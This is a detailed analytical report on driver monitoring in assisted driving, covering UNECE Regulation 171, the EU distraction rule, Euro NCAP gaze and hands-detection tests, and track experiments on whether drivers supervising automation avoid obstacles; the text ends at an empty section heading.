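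Euro NCAP now gives hand detection little weight. For its separate grading of assisted driving, the *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) allots 25 points to driver monitoring, only 5 of them for detecting hands. Systems that rely on torque alone get none of the 5. The other 20 are for detecting visual distraction, including phone use. A car with assisted driving must earn at least half of the 25 points before it can score anything for driver monitoring in its star rating. Full points for detecting distraction would meet that threshold without any hand detection.

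The same Euro NCAP grading offers 25 points for how the car reacts when the driver steers, five times as many as for detecting the driver's hands. In one test, the wheel is turned as if to avoid a pothole at 72 km/h, and the car loses points if the steering assistance resists too strongly or disengages.

### The hands-on request in Regulation 171

UNECE Regulation 171 shortened the time limits. Above 10 km/h, the car must issue a hands-on request once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for more than five seconds. It may wait up to five seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are engaged. It must escalate the request within ten seconds by adding a sound or a vibration. The escalated warning therefore comes at most about 15 seconds after the driver lets go, or 20 if the car used the delay, compared with 30 under Regulation 79. If the driver ignores every warning, the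 car keeps steering while it comes to a stop.

The hands-on request ends when the driver puts a hand back on the wheel. The driver does not have to steer or show any knowledge of the traffic, although a separate request covers where the driver looks. The optional delay already lets eye monitoring partly substitute for hand contact, and later amendments extend this much further.

### The move to hands-free driving

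The original Regulation 171 contained empty paragraphs reserved for "hands-off requirements", so its drafters evidently expected to permit hands-free driving. The 01 series of amendments permitted it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises them as allowing cars to skip hands-on requests, start manoeuvres themselves, or both. None of the parties objected, and the amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025).

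Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wanted to prevent manufacturers from avoiding the new conditions by seeking approval under the older regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), they proposed requiring cars with such features to comply with the 01 series or a later one.

The 02 series extends to manoeuvres that the car initiates away from motorways and those it initiates while withholding hands-on requests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). A car could then start changing lanes while the driver's hands are in their lap. The series also strengthens the monitoring of disengagement and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records that the World Forum's administrative committee adopted the series in June 2026. It was not yet binding in early December because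 the objection period was still running.

A proposed supplement to the 01 series would extend hands-free driving to more roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that the April draft would let cars operate without hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. A related proposal, also summarised there, defines these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between opposing traffic, and no junctions or marked pedestrian crossings at road level. Unlike motorways, they would be open to pedestrians and cyclists, and the proposal adds a test with a bicycle travelling along the road. From September 2029, countries would no longer have to accept approvals under the preceding series for cars that operate without hands-on requests on such roads.

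When UNECE's working party on automated vehicles reviewed the 02 series in January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but said that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The concern is reasonable, because a driver who neither steers nor decides when to change lanes has much the same physical role as a Level 3 driver but keeps all the duties of assisted driving.

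China, which was drafting its own national standard, asked at the same session why the regulation changed so often and whether any evaluations, surveys or feedback gathered before the amendments showed that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to repair safety deficiencies in earlier versions. This explains why the amendments were frequent, but it is not evidence of safety. The working party's chair said that it would welcome safety data from all delegations. UNECE records show that, a year earlier, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom had requested experience from deployed systems.

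### Experiments with and without hands

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test of a hands-on rule, conducted on a track near Gothenburg. Seventy-six people supervised an assisted car for 30 minutes. The car seemed very reliable, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. It followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h until that vehicle swerved away, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, so the participant had to act.

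Thirty participants had to keep their hands on the wheel and received reminders after 5 and 10 seconds if they let go. Nine of them (30%) hit the object. Of the 46 who had no such requirement, 12 (26%) hit it. With groups this small, the counts are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from roughly 17 percentage points lower under the rule to 25 points higher. The groups also differed somewhat, because 16 of the 46 came from an earlier experiment with less thorough instruction.

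For response times, Pipkorn and colleagues compared only the 60 participants who had received the same training. Drivers under the hands-on rule began to steer a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the object. The hands-free group began slightly earlier, at 1.58 seconds, but the difference was well within chance. In both groups, the first visible signs of surprise came about seven and a half seconds before the object, because drivers had glimpsed it from a crest in the road. They had plenty of time to move a hand to the wheel, so the experiment could hardly have shown the mechanical advantage of already having one there.

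That advantage should matter more when the car suddenly steers the wrong way. Pipkorn and colleagues note that a driver holding the wheel may counter-steer by reflex. They also cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers intervened more successfully when the system required their hands on the wheel after they ignored visual reminders.

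Cabrall and colleagues did find a benefit from keeping a hand on the wheel. They divided 91 university students into seven groups, two of which, with 13 students each, supervised an automated car in a desktop simulator. One of these groups kept a hand on the wheel and the other kept both hands off. During a drive of less than three minutes, the car failed to detect a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle, leaving drivers about five seconds to respond to the tree and two to the motorcycle. The group with a hand on the wheel was better at responding. All the students were also doing a memory task on a laptop beside the simulator. Neither the hands-on nor the hands-off group received warnings about where they were looking, whereas everyone in the Gothenburg experiment was reminded to watch the road.

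fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a larger project commissioned by the German car industry association VDA, compared hands-on systems with hands-free systems that monitor gaze. It combined a road trial around Munich with four simulator studies. The table gives the number of accidents in three kinds of simulated event. The totals are numbers of events, not drivers, since one driver could face several.

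| Simulated event | Hands-on system | Hands-free system |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks or the end of a lane | 5 of 116 | 2 of 133 |
| A vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals an obstacle | 1 of 60 | 5 of 97 |
| The car drifts out of its lane | 0 of 77 | 1 of 74 |
| Total | 6 of 253 (2.4%) | 8 of 304 (2.6%) |

The totals are nearly equal, and there are too few accidents to conclude much from the individual rows. fka also found that drivers of hands-free systems watched the road at least as much as drivers of hands-on systems. In the road trial, some people using a hands-on system took their hands off the wheel anyway. The trial's safety comparison is weak because it had considerably fewer hands-on than hands-free drivers.

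In several earlier studies that fka reviewed, hands-free drivers intervened less well. fka attributes the difference from its own results mainly to gaze monitoring, which its hands-free systems had. Its client had an interest in the result, but the explanation fits the other experiments fairly well. A hand on the wheel seemed to help the students whose gaze nobody was checking, and made no detectable difference in Gothenburg, where both groups had gaze reminders. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm the explanation. Even if it is right, the fka results support dropping a check on the hands only if a good check on the eyes replaces it.

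### Why contact is a weak proxy

Drivers can supervise a car without touching the wheel, as regulators who allow hands-free driving already assume. In the Gothenburg results, 34 of the 46 drivers who were free to let go of the wheel avoided the object, which supports that assumption. At most, drivers need their hands on the wheel when they must steer in less time than it takes to reach for it.

Hand contact under a hands-on rule appears to be a weak proxy for supervision. Of the 30 drivers under the rule in Gothenburg, 28 had their hands on the wheel 13.5 seconds before the object. Since 21 of the 30 avoided it (70%), between 19 and 21 of those 28 must have done so (68% to 75%). Avoiding one object is only a rough test of supervision, but hand contact was of very little use in predicting which drivers would pass it.

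The rule may be part of the reason. When drivers can choose whether to hold the wheel, reaching for it can be a sign that they have noticed a hazard. Among the Gothenburg drivers whose hands were not already on the wheel, those with little trust in the automation took hold of it a median of 2.40 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.23 seconds for those with high trust. All the crashes involved drivers with high trust. A rule that makes almost everyone hold the wheel removes most of this variation, so contact with the wheel is no longer a good indication of which drivers are supervising the automation.

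The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reached a similar judgment from investigating collisions. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls monitoring a driver's interaction with the wheel "inadequate" for ensuring engagement. But hands-free systems have failed too. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two 2024 collisions in which Ford cars using BlueCruise struck stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. The cars recorded no braking or steering before either impact. The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to distraction, which the cars' cameras had not effectively prevented.

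## Eyes on the road

In a hands-free car, most of the evidence that the driver is supervising comes from a camera. Software classifies the driver as either looking or not looking somewhere that matters for driving, based on an image of their face. The result depends on how well the software estimates the direction of gaze and on which areas the manufacturer or a regulator marked as relevant before the car went on sale.

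### From a face to a direction of gaze

The software finds the face and landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes, and works out which way the head is turned. It then estimates how far the eyes have rotated within the head, for instance from the position of the pupil relative to the infrared lamp's reflection on the eye. Together these give the driver's line of sight. The software compares that line with a stored map of the cabin to see whether it meets the windscreen, a mirror, the centre screen or the driver's lap. A timer runs while the line stays outside the areas that count as relevant.

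A 5-degree error in the estimated gaze angle shifts the estimated point of gaze by about 7 cm on a screen 75 cm away, which is enough to confuse the top of the dashboard with the bottom of the windscreen. On the road 50 metres ahead, the same error is more than 4 metres, wider than a lane. A camera with that error can show that the driver is facing the traffic, but not whether they are looking at the braking lorry or the billboard beside it.

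Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns and the eyes follow, from "lizard" movements, in which the eyes move while the face stays pointed forward. A system can detect owl movements from head position alone, but it has to track the eyes to detect lizard movements. If it loses track of the eyes, perhaps because they are behind dark lenses, it can miss a driver who is reading a phone while facing the road.

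### The visual test in Regulation 171

The original text of UNECE Regulation 171 requires an assisted car to monitor at least the driver's eye gaze. The car may use head posture when it cannot determine the gaze, or when head posture shows disengagement sooner. The driver counts as visually disengaged when the gaze or head points away from every area currently relevant to driving.

The manufacturer outlines those areas and states when each is relevant in its documents for the approval authority. A side window could therefore count as relevant at a junction but not on a motorway. Under the regulation, the dashboard and instrument panel are never relevant, but two approved cars can classify the same glance at other areas differently.

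This test is much narrower than the regulation's definition of disengagement, which covers a driver's inability to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. The camera measures only where the eyes or head point, and a driver can look at the road without registering what is happening there.

Above 10 km/h, the car must respond to a continuous look away no later than the times below.

| Time since the driver looked away | Latest permitted response | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
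|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Eyes-on request | 181 m |
| 8 s | Escalated request, with a sound, a vibration or both | 289 m |
| 13 s | Alert to take direct control | 469 m |
| 18 s | Driver-unavailability response | 650 m |

The eyes-on request combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, unless the car can confirm that the driver has seen the visual signal. The request ends when the driver looks back at a relevant area. The alert at 13 seconds requires the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, without assistance. If the driver is still disengaged at 18 seconds, the car begins a safe stop. On a motorway, a car whose system can propose or start lane changes must also be able to change lanes during that stop, where possible and safe. Manufacturers may design the car to react sooner or skip stages.

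The car also must not activate the assistance unless it can monitor the driver for disengagement. If it temporarily cannot determine where the driver is looking, it must not steer out of its lane.

A returning glance resets the visual test once it has lasted for "a sufficient duration depending on the situation", which must be at least 200 milliseconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres in that time. If a manufacturer applied only this minimum, a driver could read a phone for 4.9 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely. They would have their eyes off the road 96% of the time without triggering a request. To prevent this, UNECE requires a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as a longer re-engagement time or an immediate eyes-on request. It sets no figures for this, so the protection depends on what the manufacturer proposes and the authority accepts.

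### Changes proposed in 2026

Amendments from May 2026 would adjust the test for cars approved under the 01 series, the version that permits hands-free driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they keep the 200-millisecond minimum but limit "dashboard consideration" to 3 seconds. This appears to mean that a look at the dashboard would count as relevant to driving for up to three seconds, whereas the original text never counts it. The change makes practical sense because cars display their speed and many warnings there. Under the original text, a driver who reads an eyes-on request on the instrument panel still counts as visually disengaged while reading it. But many cars also put music and apps in the same place.

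The amendments would also add a two-second limit to the rule on manoeuvres. The original text forbids the car to start a manoeuvre if it detects a disengaged driver. The new wording would forbid this only if the driver is deemed disengaged for more than two seconds, so a quick look at the speedometer would presumably no longer block a lane change. Another amendment would add an assessment of changes in gaze direction, perhaps because a driver whose eyes never move may not be scanning the traffic.

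A parallel set, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, amends the visual test in the original version of the regulation. UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that the working party on automated vehicles adopted both sets in May and sent them for a vote in November 2026.

The same amendments would let drivers go hands-free on the "highway-like" roads described earlier, where the car would rely mainly on the gaze check. The car would have to verify the road type over at least 500 metres or 30 seconds, and prompt the driver to put their hands on the wheel at least 7 seconds before such a stretch ends. At the May session, Norway's expert asked what safety benefit the new road category would bring.

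### The European Union's distraction warning

The EU's distraction rule applies whether or not the car is assisting the driver. Regulation 171 leaves most of the boundaries to the manufacturer, but the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) define them geometrically from a standard position for the driver's eyes. A warning is compulsory only when the driver looks into Area 3, which is roughly everything below a plane that slopes down at 30 degrees from the eyes, except the windows, the windscreen and a 10-degree margin around them. Manufacturers can enlarge this area.

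At a screen 75 cm in front of the eyes, that plane is about 43 cm below eye level, and anything mounted higher is outside the compulsory area. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) considers this a serious gap. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, its automation specialist, Mütze (2024), argued that the rule catches looks at the lap or feet but misses the height at which drivers use touchscreens and mount phones. He said the warnings in cars that meet only the minimum would be "virtually useless". That is a little too strong, because the rule covers low screens and phones in the lap, but the objection is a good one because drivers commonly hold phones at dashboard height. ETSC had already proposed excluding the dashboard from the relevant areas in Regulation 171, and the drafters agreed.

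At 50 km/h or more, the EU warning must come within 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h the limit is 6 seconds. Either limit can be 1.5 seconds longer in "non-nominal" situations, where something about the driver, the car or the surroundings affects the system but stays within bounds the manufacturer has declared. Under the ordinary limits, a car at 50 km/h can cover 49 metres before the warning, while one at 49 km/h can cover 82 metres. Mütze objects that the longer limit applies on the streets where cyclists and children are most likely to be.

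He also objects to the five-second limit in Regulation 171. As he understands it, the figure combines the EU's 3.5 seconds with the 1.5-second extension, and so turns an allowance for exceptional conditions into the normal limit. Before the working party's vote in January 2024, he urged countries to choose 3.5 seconds, or preferably two, but they kept five.

Oddly, the two rules together let a car wait longer to warn a distracted driver when assistance is on. The EU rule lets the car switch off its distraction warning while an assistance system with "appropriate" driver monitoring is active. If a driver steering manually at 100 km/h looks into their lap, the car must warn them after 3.5 seconds, or 97 metres. With assistance on, it may wait five seconds, or 139 metres. One defence of the longer wait is that the assisted car keeps its lane and distance during the glance, but this defence is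 weaker if assistance also makes drivers look away more.

The thresholds in Regulation 183, the UN counterpart of this rule, are probably the same or close to them.

### What the EU test can detect

For EU approval, a test driver stares at fixed points in up to 14 zones of the cabin, including each knee, the gear shifter and the infotainment display. The test covers only the zones the car has, and the points lie within Area 3 where possible. The driver does this once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, holding each stare until a warning comes or is three seconds overdue. By default, the driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard, but a manufacturer may choose to allow them.

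If the car misses a stare, the testers retest that point up to twice, and the car fails only if it misses all three times. A system that caught each stare with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, would miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time and would pass all 28 tests about 80% of the time. The procedure is therefore good at finding a camera with a permanent blind spot, such as one that never detects a look at the left knee, but poor at finding one that misses a fifth of all long looks at random.

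In addition to this test, the Commission requires manufacturers to document repeated trials with human drivers, show that the system works for a representative part of the EU's driving population, and describe its limitations. Manufacturers must also minimise false warnings under real driving conditions, but the rule sets no maximum rate.

### Euro NCAP's driver states

Euro NCAP's protocol covers more driver states than either regulation. It allots 25 points to driver monitoring in a car's star rating and a separate 25 in its grading of assisted driving.

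| Driver state | How the protocol defines it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds | 5 |
| Short distraction | Looks away adding up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds | 5 |
| Phone use | Repeated looks at a mobile phone | 5 |
| Impairment | Drowsiness (2 points), or impairment from another cause such as alcohol (2 points) | 4 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 2 |
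| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | 2 |
| Unresponsive driver | No look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for 6 seconds or more | 2 |

The first three are "transient" states, which a driver can end at once by looking up. The others are "non-transient", because the driver usually needs time away from driving to recover. For drowsiness, the system must react by the time the driver passes level 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point self-rating, or reaches an equivalent on another measure.

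The limit on short distraction applies to a driver who reads a phone for 4.9 seconds at a time. A 0.2-second glance at the road does not reset the count, so the driver's time looking away reaches ten seconds after little more than ten seconds of driving. Euro NCAP treats the episode as over only when the driver has looked at the road long enough to interpret the situation fully. Manufacturers may use a different detection strategy and still earn the points.

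Phone use has two tiers worth 2.5 points each. The basic tier covers phone positions such as on the knee, in the lap or in a charging tray. The advanced tier covers positions in which the driver's face hardly turns, such as a phone held high on the steering wheel or in front of the instruments. The system must detect phone use in these advanced positions from eye movement alone.

Euro NCAP also counts a long look at a mirror or the instrument panel as a distraction. These looks serve the driving task, and a car can earn points for handling them without warning the driver, but it must make its emergency systems more sensitive. The three sets of rules can therefore treat the same glance quite differently. The next table assumes a glance of 4.5 seconds at 100 km/h, in good conditions, with assistance active for Regulation 171 and inactive for the EU rule.

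| Where the driver looks | Regulation 171, original text | EU distraction rule | Euro NCAP, for full points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger footwell | No request required until 5 s | Warning required, if the spot lies in Area 3 | Warning |
| Screen high on the dashboard | No request required until 5 s | No warning required | Warning |
| Door mirror | No request, if the manufacturer lists the mirror as relevant | No warning required | No warning, but more sensitive emergency systems |

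Euro NCAP also expects the car to intervene sooner when a driver does not respond. If a car issues its distraction warning after 4 seconds, it can classify the driver as unresponsive 3 seconds later, and its emergency function must intervene within 5 seconds of the start of a further, distinct warning. The whole sequence takes about 12 seconds, compared with 18 under Regulation 171. The emergency function then steers and slows the car to a safe stop or to below 10 km/h.

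### The drivers and conditions a system must cover

A camera that works only for some faces would leave other drivers unmonitored or give them constant false warnings. To earn any points for driver monitoring, a manufacturer must show that its system works for men and women from 16–18 to 80 years old, from short women to tall men, with all six Fitzpatrick skin types and with eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. The system must also work in light from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux in full daylight, and for drivers who are talking, wear face masks or clear glasses, or have beards longer than 15 centimetres.

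The requirement is weaker for some obstacles. If very dark sunglasses, a hat, a long fringe, thick eyelash makeup or a hand at the top of the wheel stops the camera from monitoring the driver, the car must notify the driver within ten seconds. "Dark" means that the lenses block the camera's own light, which is usually infrared, so lenses that look black to a person may cause no difficulty. The protocol sets requirements for lenses that pass more than 70% of that light and for those that pass less than 15%, but not for lenses in between. Its list of drivers also doesn't mention people with one eye or a squint.

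The manufacturer only has to describe any effect that eating, laughing, singing, smoking, sneezing or rubbing the eyes has on the system. That seems a realistic concession, though drivers do these things often.

### A spot check, step by step

The manufacturer supplies most of the evidence for a score, in a dossier on what the system detects and how. The dossier includes the true positive rate, which is the share of genuine cases that the system catches. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires the dossier at least two months before testing. A laboratory then checks a sample of the claims, which Euro NCAP chooses at random. The sample covers at least half of the gaze locations claimed for each type of movement, excluding those that serve the driving task.

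Suppose a manufacturer declares that its car treats a look away from the road as a long distraction after 3.5 seconds, and Euro NCAP selects an owl movement towards the passenger's side window.

1. The test driver puts on a randomly chosen item that hides part of the face, then drives attentively for at least a minute at 10 km/h or more so that the system can find the face. The tester confirms that monitoring is on by default, that one quick press cannot turn it off and that the driver cannot adjust its sensitivity.
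2. The driver holds a straight course at a steady speed between 20 and 80 km/h, here 72 km/h, and looks at the road ahead for four seconds.
3. The driver turns their head to the window. The turn may take at most 0.48 seconds, or 12 frames of the video that records the test.
4. The driver keeps looking at the window for up to five seconds. The warning should come at the declared 3.5 seconds, by which time the car has travelled 70 metres, with a tolerance of 0.2 seconds for outliers.
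5. Once the visual warning and its sound or vibration have begun, the driver looks back at the road and the test ends.

This location is one of a group of five, which also includes the passenger's face and the infotainment screen. The system must cover all five to earn the group's single point, half of which is for the warning and half for the change in the emergency systems.

The test for sleep is similar. An alert driver keeps their head level and closes their eyes for up to seven seconds, and the system should warn them after three. This shows that the camera can detect closed eyes, but not that it would recognise a tired driver whose head sinks as their eyelids droop. For drowsiness and alcohol, Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's account of how the system detects them, but reserves the right to investigate in practice.

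On the track, testers avoid rain, strong shadows and driving towards or away from direct sun, which makes the test easier for the camera. The dossier therefore has to show how the system performs when low sun flickers through trees, which may be one of the harder conditions for a camera.

Testers also drive the car on public roads and note irrelevant warnings. If a feature annoys drivers badly enough, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points for it. This discourages manufacturers from achieving a high detection rate through a system that constantly gives false alarms.

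### How much a passed spot check shows about accuracy

A car claimed to detect every kind of distraction unrelated to driving, plus both tiers of phone use, has 28 gaze locations on its list, so it must undergo at least 14 warning tests. The table shows how often different systems would pass all 14 tests if each test were a single run and misses were independent.

| Share of distractions the system detects | Chance of passing all 14 tests |
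|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

Fourteen passes without a failure make it unlikely that a system is bad, but they cannot show whether it is good or very good. Errors also tend to cluster. A camera that works poorly with narrow eye openings may pass every run with one test driver and fail most runs with another, so more runs with the same driver add little information.

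Results from many drivers on ordinary roads would settle the matter, but they are hard to find. The earlier finding that no independent performance data existed for aftermarket monitors shows how little outsiders may know. Mütze considers gaze monitoring a promising improvement but questions how well it works for the whole population in different conditions, and he notes that people can trick it.

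The true positive rate in the dossier is still the right kind of number to ask for. It measures how often the system catches drivers who are not supervising and have their eyes off the road, but it doesn't cover those who fail to supervise with their eyes on the road.

### Long glances and crashes

The case for timing glances comes largely from naturalistic studies, in which researchers fit cameras to ordinary people's cars and record everyday driving. They compare the seconds before crashes and near-crashes with ordinary moments, and usually express the difference as an odds ratio. Suppose drivers were looking away in 20 of 100 recordings of crashes and near-crashes (odds of 1 to 4) and in 100 of 900 ordinary recordings (odds of 1 to 8). The odds ratio is then 2. Because crashes are rare, this means looking away roughly doubles the risk.

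An influential 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues found, as Mütze reports it, that glances of more than two seconds for any purpose at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash compared with normal driving. Mütze uses this result to argue that five seconds is 2.5 times longer than is safe.

A review of gaze measures for the European Commission describes the threshold differently, as more than two seconds of total eyes-off-road time within a six-second window. Three 0.7-second glances at a navigation screen within that window would exceed it. If the review is right, the finding supports Euro NCAP's running total at least as well as it supports a timer on single glances, and it does not show that risk jumps once a single glance passes two seconds.

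There is still good reason to worry about long single glances away from the road. If a hazard becomes visible three seconds before impact and a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react after looking up, a one-second glance always leaves enough time. A two-second glance leaves too little time only if the hazard appears during its first half second, but a five-second glance does so if the hazard appears at any point in the first 3.5 seconds. Five separate one-second glances would not carry this danger under these simple assumptions.

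Mütze also gives much higher figures for handheld phones, with dialling raising crash risk 12-fold and reading or writing texts six-fold. These increases cannot be attributed to gaze alone, because someone who is texting has also taken a hand off the wheel and is thinking about the message.

Naturalistic studies observe drivers without assigning them to look away, which can bias the results in either direction. People who take long glances away from the road may be riskier drivers in other ways, which would exaggerate the effect of looking away. But drivers also tend to pick quiet moments to look away, which would hide some of that effect.

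### Whether the evidence carries over to assisted driving

The 2006 study concerned manual driving, where a car can drift out of its lane or close in on the vehicle ahead while the driver looks down. Driver assistance prevents much of this, so a three-second glance should usually be less dangerous with it on. The remaining danger comes from whatever the system fails to handle, such as a stationary vehicle it does not recognise.

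However, drivers look away more when the car assists them. Mütze cites a 2021 study by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers experienced with assistance were almost twice as likely to be distracted when it was active as when they drove manually. Reagan and colleagues, also in 2021, found that drivers became more disengaged the longer they used such systems, and had significantly higher odds of handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel than when driving manually.

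The risk from glances is roughly the time spent looking away, multiplied by the rate of hazards that only the driver can handle and by the chance that the driver looks up too late. If assistance doubles the time spent looking away, it has to cut the product of the other two by more than half to reduce the risk. It may well cut the rate of such hazards by far more than that on a clear motorway, but by much less in a city. The chance of looking up too late may also rise, since a driver who trusts the car has less reason to look back at the road quickly.

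The odds ratios from manual driving therefore support limits on looking away in assisted cars, but they cannot determine whether the limit should be two, 3.5 or five seconds. Choosing between them would require crash data from cars with assistance active, which Europe is poorly placed to collect. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) notes that the EU has no central agency monitoring crashes that involve assisted driving, whereas manufacturers in the United States must report them to the national road safety agency.

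## Attention that sensors cannot see

UNECE Regulation 171 defines disengagement as an inability to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene, but it requires the car to monitor only the driver's hands and the direction of their eyes or head. Its introduction describes driver monitoring as "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

The wording of the definition partly hides this gap, because it equates disengagement with "the system's determination" of the driver's inability rather than with the inability itself. On a literal reading, a driver who is looking through the windscreen but planning dinner is not disengaged until the system determines that they are. A car can therefore comply fully with the regulation even when its driver has stopped supervising.

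One provision goes slightly further, requiring the car to have some strategy for assessing whether a driver who gives no input for a prolonged period is disengaged, such as checking for drowsiness. A drowsiness check would not detect a wide-awake driver who is thinking about work. Manufacturers must also have strategies to prevent overreliance, but they demonstrate these by meeting the rules on messages, warnings, and hand and eye monitoring.

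### Four ways to watch the road without supervising

Cognitive engagement means perceiving, understanding and anticipating the traffic situation. A driver whose eyes are on the road can lack it for several reasons, and a remedy that addresses one may not address another.

In mind wandering, attention drifts to the driver's own thoughts. The NTSB describes this as unintentional, typically caused by having too little to attend to, and distinguishes it from deliberate misuse such as texting. Cognitive distraction is closely related but usually involves a competing task, such as a phone conversation. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025) defines it, following the US road safety agency, as the mental workload of a task that involves thinking about something other than driving.

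Looking without seeing is a failure of perception. A driver may look at a motorcycle without noticing it, perhaps because their mind is elsewhere or because they are looking for cars.

People who watch for a rare event lose vigilance over time, becoming slower to notice it and more likely to miss it. The NTSB cites decades of research from several industries showing that this makes people poorly suited to monitoring automation.

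Finally, a driver may see an obstacle, recognise it and keep watching it, but not act because they expect the car to respond. The driver is paying attention but is mistaken about what the car can do. A coffee break may make the driver more alert, but it won't correct that mistake.

### The Gothenburg experiments in full

The best-known evidence for this last failure comes from experiments on the test track near Gothenburg. The comparison of hands-on and hands-free drivers described earlier reanalyzed data from 76 of the participants. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports on all 106. All of them worked for Volvo Cars, but none were test drivers or developed driving automation.

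All of them took essentially the same drive. The automation worked almost faultlessly for about 30 minutes on an otherwise empty track, then the lead car swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a garbage bag. They could glimpse the object more than ten seconds before reaching it.

Thirty drivers served as a baseline. Test leaders told them to supervise the car but keep their hands off the wheel, and the car gave no reminders to pay attention. The car braked automatically two seconds before it would have hit an inflatable car. By then, only one driver had started steering, and another was asleep. In the half hour before that, 11 of the 30 had taken their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time. The longest lapse was 39.6 seconds, when a driver gazed at the centre of the steering wheel.

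The other 76 drivers had to avoid the object themselves. Sixteen had read a two-page manual about the system's limitations and their duty to supervise. The other 60 had received half an hour of training, usually in a classroom some days earlier. The training explained that the system did not detect objects on the road and what drivers should do about them. All 76 received reminders to keep their eyes on the road, and 30 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

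| Instruction | Reminders | Object | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |
| Total | | | 21 of 76 (28%) |

The reminders changed behaviour as intended. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, these 76 drivers had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for the baseline group. Pipkorn and colleagues found that all but one of the 76 watched the road throughout the last two seconds. Even so, about a third of the 21 who crashed never touched the wheel, and about half never began to steer. In the hands-on groups, seven of the nine who crashed already had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision, so most of them would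 probably have passed a check of both hands and eyes.

With only 76 drivers, the underlying crash rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%, and the differences between the five groups could easily be due to chance. The experiments therefore show that training did not come close to eliminating the crashes, but they cannot show that it was useless.

Drivers hit the inflatable car about as often (8 of 30) as the garbage bag (13 of 46), so the collisions probably can't be explained by the fact that hitting a bag is sometimes wiser than swerving into the oncoming lane. The artificial setting is a stronger objection, because the inflatable car did not look like a real one and some participants said that a collision in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous.

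### Expectation as an explanation

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes mainly to drivers' expectations. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, the drivers who crashed expected it to deal with the object, so they watched and waited. One said they did nothing "because I trusted the car". On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the event at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others.

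Trust was a poor predictor of which drivers would crash. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 of the 76 drivers as having high trust, and although this group included everyone who crashed, 25 of the 46 avoided the object. They also cite a 2018 analysis by Gustavsson and colleagues, in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite being told otherwise.

An earlier failure did not reliably correct this expectation. Halfway through the drive, the car had drifted into the next lane for each of the 16 drivers with the manual. Six of them never steered it back, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that experiencing one kind of failure may not prepare drivers for another, or that trust may recover within 15 minutes.

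The explanation relies partly on what drivers said afterwards, and a person who has just crashed may look for a reason. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the outcome could have influenced the trust ratings, so they treat the link between trust and crashing as an association.

Victor and colleagues argue that participants were attending but predicted wrongly. Some of the drivers' accounts fit looking without seeing at least as well. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not perceived the object until the lead car swerved, although their eyes were on the road when it first came into view. Victor and colleagues mention two explanations of this sort, inattentional blindness (missing something in plain view) and change blindness (missing a change in it).

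The low-trust drivers give some support to that view, since all 26 avoided the object. The time available was evidently enough for someone who did not expect the car to act. But a driver who missed the first glimpse also had less time to realise that the car was not reacting, so both failures could easily have contributed to the same crash. Three of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised early that they needed to intervene, which neither explanation readily accounts for.

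### Results from other experiments

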